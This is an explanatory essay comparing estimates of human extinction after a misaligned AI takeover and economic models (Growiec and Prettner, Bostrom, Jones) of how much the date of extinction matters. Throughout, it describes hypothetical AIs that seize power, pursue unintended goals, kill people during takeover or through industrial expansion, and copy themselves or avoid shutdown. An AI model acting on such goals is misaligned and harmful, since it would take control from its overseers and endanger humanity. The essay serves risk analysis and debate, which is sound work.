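RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, RohanS estimates an 80% chance that this will stay true up to the first superintelligences, or 72% overall. Even if it does, RohanS puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because of the rare cases in which the AI behaves differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals, though he wasn't confident.

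If RohanS is right, an AI that took over might treat people well for a long time before a situation exposed the flaw in its goals. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the AI would more likely have been dangerous from the start, and people would live only until it no longer needed them or had a better use for their land.

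## How likely each outcome is thought to be

Few people have estimated how likely humanity is to die out if an AI takes over. The most detailed estimate is Greenblatt's, in Redwood Research's notes from 2025. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die, and that the chance of extinction within 300 years is around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he gives a number for almost every step, so readers can change any number they disagree with and see how much the overall estimate changes.

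### How Greenblatt arrives at 25%

Most of the 25% comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then puts a 20% chance on a small motive not being enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing against other AIs. The chance that the AI has a motive and that the motive is enough is therefore

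0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or around 70%. Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would probably save people even in these difficult cases. To allow for this, he cuts the 20% to about 15%, which raises the product to 0.72. The possibility that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly improves people's chances a little more.

Greenblatt's estimates leave roughly a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. He puts extinction from this cause at 15% but doesn't explain why only some of these cases kill everyone. One explanation could be that the AI has no motive to spare anyone in that 15%, since he expects everyone to die under that condition. In the other 10%, the AI might have some motive but save only part of humanity.

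Greenblatt adds two smaller causes. The AI might actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that he would count them as dead. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone. The takeover itself could also be lethal, and he includes here any killing that helps the AI stay in power and any failed attempts by other AIs. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The three causes add up to

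15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Simple addition counts some cases twice. If the three causes were independent, the chance that at least one of them led to extinction would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

For expected deaths, Greenblatt assumes that everyone dies in the 25% of cases with extinction and that about 35% of people die in the rest:

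0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

The calculation gives little indication of when extinction would happen. Extinction through the takeover itself would be immediate, but that accounts for only 5 of the 24 percentage points. The other 19 points are for extinction that could happen at any time in the 300 years. If the AI's industry doubled every year or two, as Binder thinks possible, extinction from industrial expansion would probably come within a few decades of the first robot factories and would be very unlikely in the last 100 years of the period.

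The input that matters most is Greenblatt's 85% chance that the AI would have some motive to keep humans alive. A commenter on the notes puts that chance at 10–15% at most. The commenter gives about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to deals with humans in other branches of the quantum world, and 5–10% to deals with aliens. If the chance of any motive is 10–15%, the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning makes extinction from industrial expansion alone 85–90% likely. Changing this one guess therefore changes the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of more than three.

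### Other estimates that assume a takeover

Greenblatt has lowered his estimates. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that nobody would survive if it did. Together these make extinction 33% likely after such a takeover. Later in the same discussion, he felt that the 50% should be more like a third. He also edited his original comment to give perhaps a 40% chance of more than half of humanity dying and a 20% chance of more than 99% dying, which would put extinction at 20% at most.

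The definitions also changed. In 2023 Greenblatt didn't count it as killing if an AI let everyone live a normal lifespan but didn't let human civilisation continue. If an AI treated people well but prevented them from having children, humanity would be extinct in little more than a century. The 2023 estimate excludes this case, but the 2025 estimate includes it because it covers extinction caused by the takeover within 300 years.

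In the same comments, Christiano thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. He gave no separate figure for extinction. His 50% would include a takeover that killed three billion people and left five billion alive.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects around 89% of people to die if an AI takes over. He thinks a partial massacre is unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and then either they would win or the AI would exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also expects a rogue AI to be less rational than Greenblatt assumes, so it might kill people even if doing so badly hurt its own interests.

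Levin's overall forecast has three parts:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

The 89% follows if only the first two parts count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second. Expected deaths are then 29% + 4% = 33% of humanity, and dividing by the 37% chance of a takeover gives 89%. A takeover that killed almost nobody would then fall in the other 63% and wouldn't lower this average. If a third of that 63% were takeovers of this kind, expected deaths given a takeover would drop to 33/58, or 57%, which is close to Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a takeover.

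Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. They would replace Greenblatt's 85% with a number close to zero, because they doubt that training would make an AI care about people even slightly. But Soares said in the comments on his post that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or inside an asteroid turned into a computer. He would still count most of these outcomes as death, because the AI would have destroyed people's bodies first.

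### Estimates of the date

Hardly anyone estimates how long humans would last after a takeover. One forum commenter expects extinction "within decades" of humans losing all power. Asked why it would take that long, the commenter described several scenarios they couldn't rule out. Industrial by-products might gradually poison people, or the AI might kill everyone quickly but only long after taking power. It might also destroy industrial civilisation at once but put off killing the survivors because doing so wasn't worth the effort. The commenter also thought very fast disasters were plausible, and said that what happens after a takeover is extremely hard to predict.

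Two scenarios give a timeline. AI 2027 puts about two and a half years between the loss of control and the killing, and Critch forecasts that the last people would most likely die in the 2040s. Growiec and Prettner's figure of 78 years isn't a forecast, because it comes from a model with a made-up level of risk.

In a 2023 forecasting study, a participant under the pseudonym Blake questioned why forecasters expect an AI to kill people within a human lifetime. Blake argued that an AI that could live forever might have no reason to rush and could sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator replied with Soares's two reasons to hurry, which are that galaxies are receding and that a rival AI might emerge. Another participant thought the AI would hurry to leave Earth because nearly all resources are elsewhere. If Blake is right, a forecast that stops at 2100 could miss much of the risk.

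### Older surveys

Surveys include many more people but rarely cover what would happen after a takeover. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

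The institute then tried to find out why the two groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in the spring of 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The discussion hardly brought the groups closer together, and by the end the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

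Participants also estimated the risk of extinction separately. The worried group's medians were 12% for AI causing extinction intentionally by 2100, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally, and 0.5% for humans causing it with AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and more kinds of disaster, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median probability of at least one such disaster was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the groups expected the disasters at very different times. The yearly risk in the table is the constant hazard rate that would produce each group's figure for a period, given that no such disaster had happened earlier.

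| Period | Worried group | Yearly risk | Sceptics | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

The worried participants think people are probably safe if nothing terrible has happened by 2100, while the sceptics expect the yearly risk to be highest in the century after that. The figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly to each group's total.

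These are calendar dates, not years since a takeover. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. If an AI took over in 2045 and people died out in 2095, the extinction would fall in the same row as one on the day of the takeover. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never", so they must expect many of the disasters to happen before any takeover, from causes such as human misuse of AI.

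Even the worried group's members don't seem to expect AI dominance to usually lead to extinction. If the typical member thought AI would probably be dominant by 2045 and saw about a 15% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, the chance of extinction by 2100 given AI dominance would be at most about 30%. This bound is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. Dominance also includes cases where people willingly hand over power and benefit, so the figure for a misaligned takeover alone could be higher.

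Under the study's main question, an outcome counted as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if its population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, Greenblatt said this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expects from AI. He expects the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and the AI to keep some humans alive. The definition would exclude a takeover that left eight billion people powerless in a booming economy. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a clear enough way to tell whether it had been met.

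AI Impacts' 2023 survey is much larger, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents had to assume that AI better than humans at every task would exist at some point, and divide 100% between five long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst option, quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* as "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was about 5%. Researchers who considered permanent disempowerment extremely bad would have counted it under that option too. The question set no deadline, so extinction next year and extinction in a thousand years counted equally.

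The format of a question can greatly change the answers when the probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post about the institute's methods, describes another of the institute's surveys, from 2023. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the survey asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Professional forecasters would presumably be more consistent, but this result is a good reason not to rely much on small percentages from the general public.

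All of these answers are at least three years old. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought there was only a 1% chance that, by 2030, evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. They said such a finding would raise their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their forecasts show how people reasoned then, but the sceptics may give different numbers now.

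### Recent polls

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, is unusual in specifying how to count delayed extinction. Respondents were to count it as extinction if it followed gradual disempowerment by AI. Among twelve people, the median estimate for the chance of mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, though only five to seven people answered each of the last three polls. About 80% of the 21 people who answered another question didn't consider disempowerment to be doom, so their p(doom) would exclude it, whereas Growiec and Prettner include it.

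In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey had no question about extinction alone. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought extinction was fairly hard to bring about and expected it to come mostly from events such as nuclear war after a collapse.

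Critics said the meeting's organisers had mostly invited people who already shared a set of views. One estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter pointed to the much wider spread in the 2022 tournament, where the middle 90% of nonzero answers for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer forecasts, collected from experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median forecast for a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A disaster needed to cause only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to count, so these forecasts are almost no guide to the chance of extinction.

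### Comparing the figures

| Who | Condition | Outcome | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Extinction | 300 years | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Deaths among people now alive | Not stated | 50% expected |
| Greenblatt, 2023, first figures | Misaligned takeover | Extinction | Not stated | 33% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Billions of deaths | Not stated | About 50% |
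| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | Deaths | Not stated | 89% expected |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | Extinction | Not stated | Near-certain |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | None | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | None | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
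| AI researchers, 2023 | AI better than humans at every task | "Extremely bad" | Long run | 5% |
| Forum poll, 2025 | AGI | Mass loss of life | Not stated | 15% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they measure different things. For example, Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on a takeover and excludes survival without power, while the safety leaders' 25% includes such survival and allows for the chance that no takeover ever happens. *Levels of Doom* points out that "doom" is also ambiguous about timing, because people rarely say when they would check whether it had happened.

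To get an overall probability, an estimate that assumes a takeover must be multiplied by the chance of a takeover. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on the 2026 survey, put that chance at about 35% within ten years and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next decade. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt but put the chance of a takeover at 2% would get 0.5%. Two people's overall forecasts can therefore differ widely even if they agree about what a ruling AI would do.

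Much of the disagreement is about forecasts that nobody can check yet. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models in *Why They Disagree* to compare arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about values or current facts. New evidence could in principle bring the two sides closer. But when Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, they found that learning the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

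People who agree on the total probability of extinction might still disagree about how much of it falls soon after the takeover. Greenblatt's 5% for the takeover itself comes closest to an estimate of immediate extinction, but he gives no figure for extinction after a decade or a century. A survey could ask for the chance that anyone is still alive 5, 50 and 300 years after a misaligned takeover. The answers would give three points on the survival curve M(t), which so far exists only in models.

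## How much the date of extinction matters

If an AI is going to wipe out humanity, most people would rather it happened in a century than tomorrow. The value of the delay depends on what people gain during that century and on how much they care about what would have come after. Growiec and Prettner calculate this for a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants what is best for humanity and must choose whether to develop transformative AI.

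### Fast growth until extinction, or slow growth without AI

If the planner decides against the AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever and nobody dies out. If the planner develops it, the AI takes over, consumption grows much faster, and humanity dies out T years later. The value of the second option is

W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(C₀e^(gt)) dt

C₀ is consumption at the takeover, g is its growth rate, and u converts consumption into wellbeing. The sum stops at T, the date of extinction, because there is no wellbeing to count after it. The same formula, with g at 1.75% and no end date, gives the value of going without AI. Growiec and Prettner look for the T at which the two options have equal value. The planner accepts the AI only if extinction would come later than that.

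If the planner's discount rate, ρ, is 3% a year, a benefit 23 years away counts half as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit a century away counts 5% as much.

Risk aversion, θ, is the same quantity as γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or log C if θ = 1

If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, so wellbeing can never rise above 1. When wellbeing is already close to that limit, a planner can gain little from more growth but would still lose a lot from extinction.

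The table gives the results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column is for a different gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at the takeover or turns out to be safe forever.

| θ | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
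| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

If θ is 0.7, endless growth of 30% a year has infinite value under this formula, so the planner would take any chance of getting it, however small.

Growiec and Prettner now treat 1.5 as the realistic value of θ. As recently as February 2026, Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of seminar slides, used 2. The change raised the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 360. (One sentence in the revised paper puts the new figure at 0.0028%, but this is a misprint for 0.28%.)

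Most empirical estimates of θ are above 1, but they come from how individuals behave with their own money. Nobody knows whether the same values apply to how much risk humanity should take with its existence, which Growiec and Prettner call "uncharted territory". They also suspect that a few politicians and company leaders will actually decide how much risk to take, and that these people are unusually willing to take risks. A θ of 1 or less might therefore be more useful for predicting their decision than for judging what humanity should do.

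### Why patience works in both directions

A more patient planner accepts certain extinction only at a later date. With θ at 1 and 30% growth, the earliest acceptable date is 30 years after the takeover at a discount rate of 5%, 42 years at 3%, 85 years at 1% and 267 years at 0.2%. The planner gives up everything after extinction, and those years matter more to someone who discounts them less.

But with the same θ, a patient planner also accepts a higher chance of immediate extinction. The limit rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 45% at 3%, 69% at 1% and 88% at 0.2%. A patient planner loses more from immediate extinction, but also loses more by missing out on the growth, since most of its benefits are far in the future. When θ is 1, the benefits of fast growth never run out. As the discount rate approaches zero, only the two growth rates matter, and the acceptable risk approaches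 1 − 0.0175/0.3, or 94%.

This pattern does not hold for higher θ in Growiec and Prettner's own results, although they present it as general. With θ at 2, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction falls from 0.0013% at a discount rate of 5% to 0.0002% at 0.2%. In this case even slow growth eventually brings people close to the maximum wellbeing, so AI only gets them there sooner. To a patient planner, that gain is small compared with the loss of the whole future.

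### How rich people are at the start

The results for θ above 1 depend heavily on C₀. Growiec and Prettner set it to today's consumption, in multiples of subsistence, but they don't give the number. It can be worked out from their results. If θ is 1, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is

p = 1 − (log C₀/ρ + 0.0175/ρ²) / (log C₀/ρ + 0.3/ρ²)

When ρ is 0.03, their result of 0.4536 implies a log C₀ of about 10.8, or a C₀ of about 47,000. The same value also reproduces their results for both the date and the immediate risk when θ is 1.5 and 2.

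Taken literally, this means people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. The number looks more like a year's consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If a person needs $1,000 a year to survive, someone who spends $50,000 consumes 50 times subsistence. The world average is lower, perhaps closer to ten times.

Here are the same calculations for the three starting levels, again with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Each entry gives the earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, then the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction.

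| Starting consumption | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times subsistence | 42 years, 45% | 196 years, 0.28% | 379 years, 0.001% |
| 50 times subsistence | 29 years, 68% | 82 years, 8.8% | 151 years, 1.1% |
| 10 times subsistence | 25 years, 77% | 55 years, 20% | 97 years, 5.5% |

The difference is largest when θ is 2. At 47,000 times subsistence, people already have 99.998% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so no amount of growth could justify more than a tiny risk. At 50 times subsistence they have 98%, and at 10 times they have 90%, so they have more to gain from growth.

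With a more plausible starting level, the planner is still cautious, but much less so. Starting at ten times subsistence, with a θ of 1.5, the planner would accept a 20% chance of immediate extinction, which is within the 10–25% range that Growiec and Prettner attribute to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. So their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would want AI to be almost completely safe depends on the starting level as well as on θ. They posted replication files in May 2026, so other economists can rerun the model with a different starting level.

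The starting level also affects their result for a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption. A planner with θ above 1 would accept a small risk of this kind, but the limit is too low for their numerical method to detect, so they conclude that the planner would never accept one. With a starting level of 50 times subsistence and a θ of 2, the planner would accept an ε of up to about 0.00002, a twentieth of the rough guess of 0.00043 that follows from Stern's figure for today's risk.

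### What a delay is worth

When θ is above 1, discounting roughly converts the acceptable date of extinction into the acceptable immediate risk. At a discount rate of 3%, an event 196 years away has a weight of e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28%. So the planner regards certain extinction in year 196 as about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction at the takeover.

The same formula gives the value of any delay. If people are already close to maximum wellbeing, extinction in year T causes e^(−ρT) times as great a loss as immediate extinction. The table gives this fraction.

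| Discount rate | Extinction in year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 3% | 74% | 22% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

At a discount rate of 3%, a delay of 50 years removes more than three quarters of the loss, so the planner should tolerate about four and a half times as much risk of extinction in year 50 as at the takeover. Growiec and Prettner's results support this. With θ at 1.5 and an immediate risk of 0.003%, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI turns lethal after 50 years. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the same delay hardly matters.

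Delaying extinction reduces the loss by less when θ is 1, because people would have been richest in the years they miss. At 3%, the loss from extinction in year 100 is then 12% of the loss from immediate extinction with Growiec and Prettner's starting level, or 16% with a starting level of 50 times subsistence.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much of its consumption society should give up every year, forever, to make a risky AI completely safe. With θ at 1, it should give up 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years and 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If consumption starts at 50 times subsistence, these shares are 89% and 75%. For comparison, the economists cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their calculation assumes that the forgone consumption buys perfect safety, which no research programme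 can guarantee.

In the decision tree's worked example, a ruling AI might kill people at either time. It has a 30% chance of being misaligned from the outset and, if it isn't, a 30% chance of failing later. Growiec's slides use the same two values. With θ at 1, the planner accepts these risks if the later failure comes at least 18 years after the takeover.

With θ at 2, the slides give 1,785 years, which can't be right. The immediate risk alone would remove 30% of the future's value for the planner, while fast growth would add about a thousandth of 1%. No date for the later failure would be late enough to make up for that loss. The revised paper leaves this result out and uses much smaller risks.

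All these figures assume that people benefit from the growth until they die. No date would be acceptable if an indifferent AI gave people nothing or kept their consumption at today's level, since they would do better without AI. If the economy grew by 30% a year but human consumption grew by only 5%, the earliest acceptable date with θ at 1 would be 92 years after the takeover instead of 42. A delay is therefore worth most if the AI looks after people well and later kills them because of an omission in its goals or a side effect it failed to notice.

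### The paradox of doom

The value of a delay depends heavily on the discount rate, and one reason to discount the future is that people might not be there to see it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a constant background risk of extinction adds to the discount rate, ρ, so a planner who would otherwise use 3% uses 4% if the background risk is 1% a year.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of human extinction with the risk of an individual death. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes and a 1% chance of dying in a human extinction. If they care only about themselves, both kinds of death are equally bad, and they discount the future by about 3% a year. If they care about their descendants as much as themselves, and births keep the family at a constant size, they discount it by only about 1%. Their descendants can still enjoy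 the future if they die from ordinary causes, but not if everyone dies.

In a third version, people care about the survival of their genes. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so having children only partly offsets the risk of death, and extinction risk still counts in full.

Paradoxically, people who expect extinction have less reason to prevent it. In the simplest case, with a constant population and no other reason to discount the future, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and 50 years if it is 2%. Preventing a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction this year would then gain humanity a year on average at the lower risk, but only about 18 days at the higher risk, because something else would probably kill everyone soon anyway. Growiec and Prettner think this may help to explain why people spend so little on preventing catastrophes.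 They also give a simpler explanation, that people dismiss extinction because it has never happened.

The paradox is much weaker if most of the danger comes at the takeover. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of immediate extinction, but the risk falls to 0.1% a year if it survives. Humanity would then last another 1,000 years on average, so reducing the chance of extinction at the takeover by 0.1 percentage points again adds a year to its expected survival. People who think the risk will soon be over, like the worried forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, therefore have more reason to work on reducing it than people who expect a high risk every year.

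Extinction risk is far too small to explain how impatient people are. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in typical models of the whole economy. At 33%, extinction in 20 years would be about a thousandth as bad as extinction today. Few people would endorse that conclusion, so people's choices between small payments now and later are probably a poor guide to how they value human survival.

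### If AI also extends lives

Growiec and Prettner describe the economist Chad Jones's 2024 model as a one-off gamble. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead describes it as a model in which AI speeds up growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year, and the planner decides how many years to run the AI.

In either version, the danger ends at some point and humans choose whether to face it. After a takeover, humans can't switch the AI off once they are rich enough, so Growiec and Prettner need to ask when the AI would kill them.

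Jones also finds that the planner accepts far more risk if AI lowers the death rate. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but they still want to live longer. A cure for ageing could therefore justify a risk that a bigger economy couldn't. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favour developing AI but leave this effect out of their main calculations.

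Bostrom's paper takes this much further. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone as soon as someone launches it, launching it raises life expectancy when

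(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He points out that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and that those who want to ban it can't offer anyone now alive a future without death.

The 97% limit depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting also lowers the limit, because most of the extra years are centuries away. With the same death rates and a discount rate of 3%, the limit for the 1,400-year case is about 44%.

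Bostrom argues that if safety research is making progress, waiting to launch a superintelligence reduces the risk. He calculates that companies should often wait a few months or years. He favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, since researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. But he warns that a badly organised pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work into secret military projects.

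### People now alive and the whole future

Bostrom's calculation takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might live in the future. The two perspectives lead to almost opposite conclusions about how much the date of extinction matters.

Suppose an AI takes over, lets people live out ordinary lifespans, and kills everyone 100 years later. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left would lose 320 billion years of life if they died at the takeover. With a century's delay, nearly all of them would die of other causes before the AI killed anyone. If only these people's years of life count, the delay removes almost the entire loss.

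If all future people count equally, the delay makes hardly any difference. Evidence from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggests that humanity could probably last at least 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks, and a century is about 0.1% of that. If humanity could last forever, extinction at any date would be an infinite loss to a planner who didn't discount the future. Growiec and Prettner point out that the planner would then always choose survival without AI over AI with certain extinction, however late the extinction came.

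Someone who weighs the whole future might also think that most of the loss happens at the takeover. If humanity's chance to use the resources of other stars matters most, humans lose that chance when the AI takes power. Whether they then die out in a year, in a century or never makes much less difference. But someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake would still see a great difference between extinction and permanent disempowerment.

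Life extension makes the contrast sharper. Bostrom's model includes only immediate death or success, but his figures can also be applied to a delayed extinction. Suppose an AI ends ageing at the takeover and kills everyone T years later. On average, people now alive would then live for another

1,400 × (1 − e^(−T/1,400)) years

This comes to 40 years when T is about 41. If the AI waited a century, the average would be 97 years, more than twice what people can expect without AI. By life expectancy alone, people now alive would be better off under an AI that was certain to kill everyone in 100 years than with no superintelligence. From the impersonal perspective, the same AI would be almost as catastrophic as one that killed everyone on the first day.

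The average also hides a conflict between generations. If the AI killed everyone after 41 years, an 80-year-old with eight years left would gain 33 years of life, while a child with 75 years left would lose 34. Bostrom acknowledges a similar conflict over when to launch superintelligence. He thinks people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should usually prefer an earlier launch. He argues that if society gives priority to the worst off, that is another reason to hurry.

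### Objections to counting years of life

Bostrom's arithmetic would also seem to justify killing most people. Suppose an AI could give 3% of people another 1,400 years, but only by killing the other 97%. The average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 that people can expect now, but hardly anyone would consider this acceptable.

A defender of the calculation could reply that in Bostrom's gamble everyone faces the same risk, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else's benefit. That reply is less convincing if the AI chooses the survivors by lottery, because each person then has the same 3% chance of a very long life as in a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction. The main difference is that the lottery is sure to leave 240 million people alive, whereas the gamble will probably leave none. Someone who cares about humanity's future should therefore greatly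 prefer the lottery. If the lottery still seems monstrous, average life expectancy can't be all that matters, and it is hard to see why we should judge the gamble by that alone.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, especially since much of Bostrom's earlier work was about their importance. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal perspective for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers might act on it and he might not get the chance to publish the rest.

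Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores what people want. Many people alive today care about what happens after their death, so there is some reason to count the future even under a theory that counts only existing people. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only for those already alive, and he thinks it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

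Even if the gamble were good for most people, Häggström thinks nobody should take it on their behalf without asking them. Requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict. He suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.
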